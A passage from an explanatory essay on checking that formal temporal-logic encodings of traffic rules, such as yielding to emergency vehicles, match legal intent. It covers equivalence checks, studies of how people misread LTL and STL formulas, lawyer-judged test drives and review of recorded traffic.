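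The equivalence check works only if the engineers agree on the predicates in advance, as the Australian copyright coders did with their key terms, but nobody then checks those predicates. If both engineers use the same wrong definition of "approaching", the equivalence check can't detect the error.

The engineers may also make the same mistake independently. If half of all engineers misunderstand an operator, two chosen at random will share the misunderstanding a quarter of the time, and their formulas may then agree perfectly.

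Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, combine equivalence verification with model checking. They say that keeping digital rules true to the original intent is an important, unresolved problem because the wording of traffic law often contains hidden assumptions. Equivalence verification finds differences between two statements of a rule. Model checking complements it by exploring what can happen in a model, which can reveal an unwanted outcome that both statements allow.

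Wan and colleagues conclude that their procedure produces sound digital rules. In their experiments, they used rules in metric temporal logic to assess violations by simulated vehicles, and found the rules easy to incorporate into simulation platforms and driving systems. The finding is useful, but an incorrect rule would be just as easy to incorporate. Someone could measure how well the procedure preserves intent by planting known errors in a set of rules and counting how many the procedure finds.

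### Whether people can read formulas

Another check is to translate the formula back into plain language and compare the result with the intended meaning. This can fail if the translation is too literal. A word-for-word translation of the first emergency formula reads "whenever an emergency vehicle approaches, the car eventually yields", which is almost the engineer's original sentence, so it seems right. A better translation would add that the car may yield at any later time, even an hour later. A language model can write such explanations quickly, but a model that has learned how drivers should behave may describe the sensible rule instead of the formula it was given.

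If readers reliably understood the formula, they could study it directly and skip the translation. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic. They began the project after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk, and nobody in the audience noticed. To find out what confused people, they first had 90 students at a US university write and answer questions. They then tested a class of 57 students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 further students who explained their reasoning aloud.

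| Wrong answers | Students | Researchers | Students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the emergency rule would apply only to the first moment of a trip. When reading formulas, about half the students in the larger class thought that "*p* until *q*" could be true even if *q* never happened. Someone who thinks this might write "stay aside until the ambulance has passed", not realising that the car breaks the formula if the ambulance turns off before reaching it.

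Some people also think that "*p* until *q*" requires *p* to stop when *q* begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reading with the correct one in teaching material about such misconceptions. One of its formulas is "no cookie until homework done". In the logic, the child may not have a cookie before finishing the homework, and may or may not have one afterwards. On the mistaken reading, the child has to get a cookie as soon as the homework is done.

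Experts make these mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues give "(always red) until not red" as a typical wrong answer, but they wrongly call it unsatisfiable. Any trace in which the red light is off at the start satisfies it, because an "until" formula is true whenever its right-hand side already holds. A solver would have found such a trace immediately.

A later study by many of the same researchers, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, compared three tasks: judging whether a trace satisfies a formula, describing a formula in English, and writing one. The first three groups in the table worked mainly with a version of the logic for traces that end:

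| Share of wrong answers | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Computer science students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a specialist symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Engineering course, before a lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Engineering course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the groups answered different selections of questions. The researchers did worse than the computer science students, but the students had just had lectures on both versions of the logic. Fewer than half of the researchers claimed to know the finite version, and some had only 15 minutes. The engineering students improved slightly after a lecture, even though the second test was harder. Every group judged traces much better than they wrote formulas. Guessing gets half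 of yes-or-no questions right, which lowers the error rates in the first column, but rates of 2% and 3% are far below what guessing alone would produce.

### Judging every drive that a formula allows

Validating a specification is harder than judging one trace, because it requires considering every trace the specification allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested validation with 62 adults, most of them volunteers from the general public and the rest from formal methods research groups. The test used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red players. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, and chose among three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some such plan loses, or no plan can satisfy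 it.

The participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to approve specifications. They were more often right than wrong about valid ones, but more often wrong than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A reader of the first emergency formula could do the same by picturing a car that pulls aside promptly, seeing that the formula allows it, and checking no further. In validation, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved specification permits harm. Siu and colleagues also found traces of this bias when they reanalysed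 the answers from *Little Tricky Logic*.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to how accurately they answered. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, although the correlation was weak. The 13 most experienced participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

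Hurley and colleagues tried to improve on this with a method from teaching. They divided 55 adults into three groups and gave each person ten specifications for a similar game. The first group only judged whether each specification was valid. The second had to draw example routes before answering, either three winning routes that satisfied the specification to support "valid" or one losing route to support "invalid". The third did the same, and a program told them whether each route satisfied the specification.

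Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. This doesn't show progress since the earlier study, because participants chose between two answers instead of three, and the specifications were longer. The scoring also put the group with feedback at a disadvantage. Participants who failed three times to draw a suitable route could give up and guess, but Hurley and colleagues counted these guesses as wrong. The task may also have reinforced the bias towards approval, since three winning routes were enough to answer "valid", even though a single losing route anywhere on the grid would have proved that answer wrong.

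The grid games are artificial, and an engineer who works with traffic rules every day would know the subject better than these participants knew capture the flag. But familiarity can also mislead. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in another formal language fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real things. Someone reading a formula about ambulances may likewise fill in sensible conditions from memory that the formula doesn't state. An expert reader's approval is therefore weak evidence that a formula is right. Translation scores that depend on people judging formulas have the same problem.

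Software could instead show the reader drives that the formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes the STL Debugger, which generates examples for a formula so that whoever wrote it can see where it differs from what was intended and revise it. The researchers used the tool on their own formulas for dangerous traffic scenarios and found it helpful even for people with a background in logic. That is encouraging, but they were assessing a tool they advocate, and a trial like Hurley and colleagues' would be better evidence. The examples would have to include the worst behaviour that the formula permits, not just typical behaviour.

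### Asking lawyers about drives

An engineer describes or simulates a situation, a lawyer decides whether the driver complied, and a program compares the lawyer's decision with the formula's result. This catches errors in the predicates as well as in the logic, if the lawyer sees the whole scene and not just the values of the predicates. It also tests the restatement, because the lawyer applies the law itself.

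Maierhofer and colleagues wrote scenarios by hand for each of their junction rules. In one, signs give priority to a car coming from the left, and the car from the right fails to give way. A formula that applied the general German rule of giving way to traffic from the right would flag the wrong driver. Lawyers commented on the formalisation, but the researchers devised the scenarios. The test would be stronger if lawyers decided the correct verdicts before seeing the formula's output, and wrote some of the scenarios themselves.

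Decided court cases are a good source of scenarios because each comes with facts and an authoritative verdict. The Australian copyright project planned to build its tests from such cases but tried out only a few. Court cases are a biased sample, though, because drives without incident rarely lead to litigation.

An engineer can test whether a set of scenarios is thorough by deliberately altering the formula and checking whether any verdict changes. Deleting "eventually" from the second emergency formula, so that the car has to yield instantly, changes the verdict on the driver who pulled aside after 5 seconds. But changing the limit from 10 seconds to 100 changes none of the five verdicts in the table, so the set should include a drive in which the car pulls aside after, say, 11 seconds. Scenarios just either side of each threshold are especially useful, and judging them also requires the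 lawyer to decide whether the threshold is in the right place.

### Running the formula on recorded traffic

Recorded traffic contains situations that nobody thought to write down. An engineer can quickly find a rule that is too strict by running the formula on thousands of recorded drives and inspecting the ones it flags.

Reviewing only flagged drives can't reveal that a formula is too lenient. The first emergency formula would flag almost nobody, and its author might take this as a sign of good driving. So someone also has to review drives that passed, and should choose them carefully. Suppose an emergency vehicle approached in ten of 10,000 recordings. A random sample of 100 would probably miss all ten. If the engineer first uses the vacuity test to discard drives in which the rule never applied, only those ten remain, and she can watch them all and will notice if a driver blocked an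 ambulance for ten minutes.

### Combining the checks

The checks work best together because they fail for different reasons. Lawyers should approve the restatement first, since every later step depends on it. Two people can then write formulas independently, and programs can look for contradictions, impossible duties and differences between the two versions. A lawyer judges a drive that illustrates each difference, as well as drives near each threshold and the worst drives that the formula still allows. Last, reviewers check recorded drives, looking at flagged drives and non-vacuous passes separately. Engineers can rerun the drives that lawyers judged whenever the law or the software changes.

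This much work on one rule seems proportionate if the rule's failure could kill someone, but it would be excessive for a rule about indicator lights. Asking a lawyer about 20 well-chosen drives would probably find more errors than asking an expert to read the formula again.

An assumption that everyone shares can pass all of these checks. In the emergency-vehicle example, "approaching" means that the vehicle is behind the car. Two engineers who use that predicate will write equivalent formulas. Lawyers who judge the five drives will agree with the combined formula, since the ambulance comes from behind in every drive that includes one. But an ambulance can cross a junction from the side while the car has a green light. If the car drives into its path, the formula is satisfied, and the vacuity test discards the recording as a drive in which no emergency vehicle approached.
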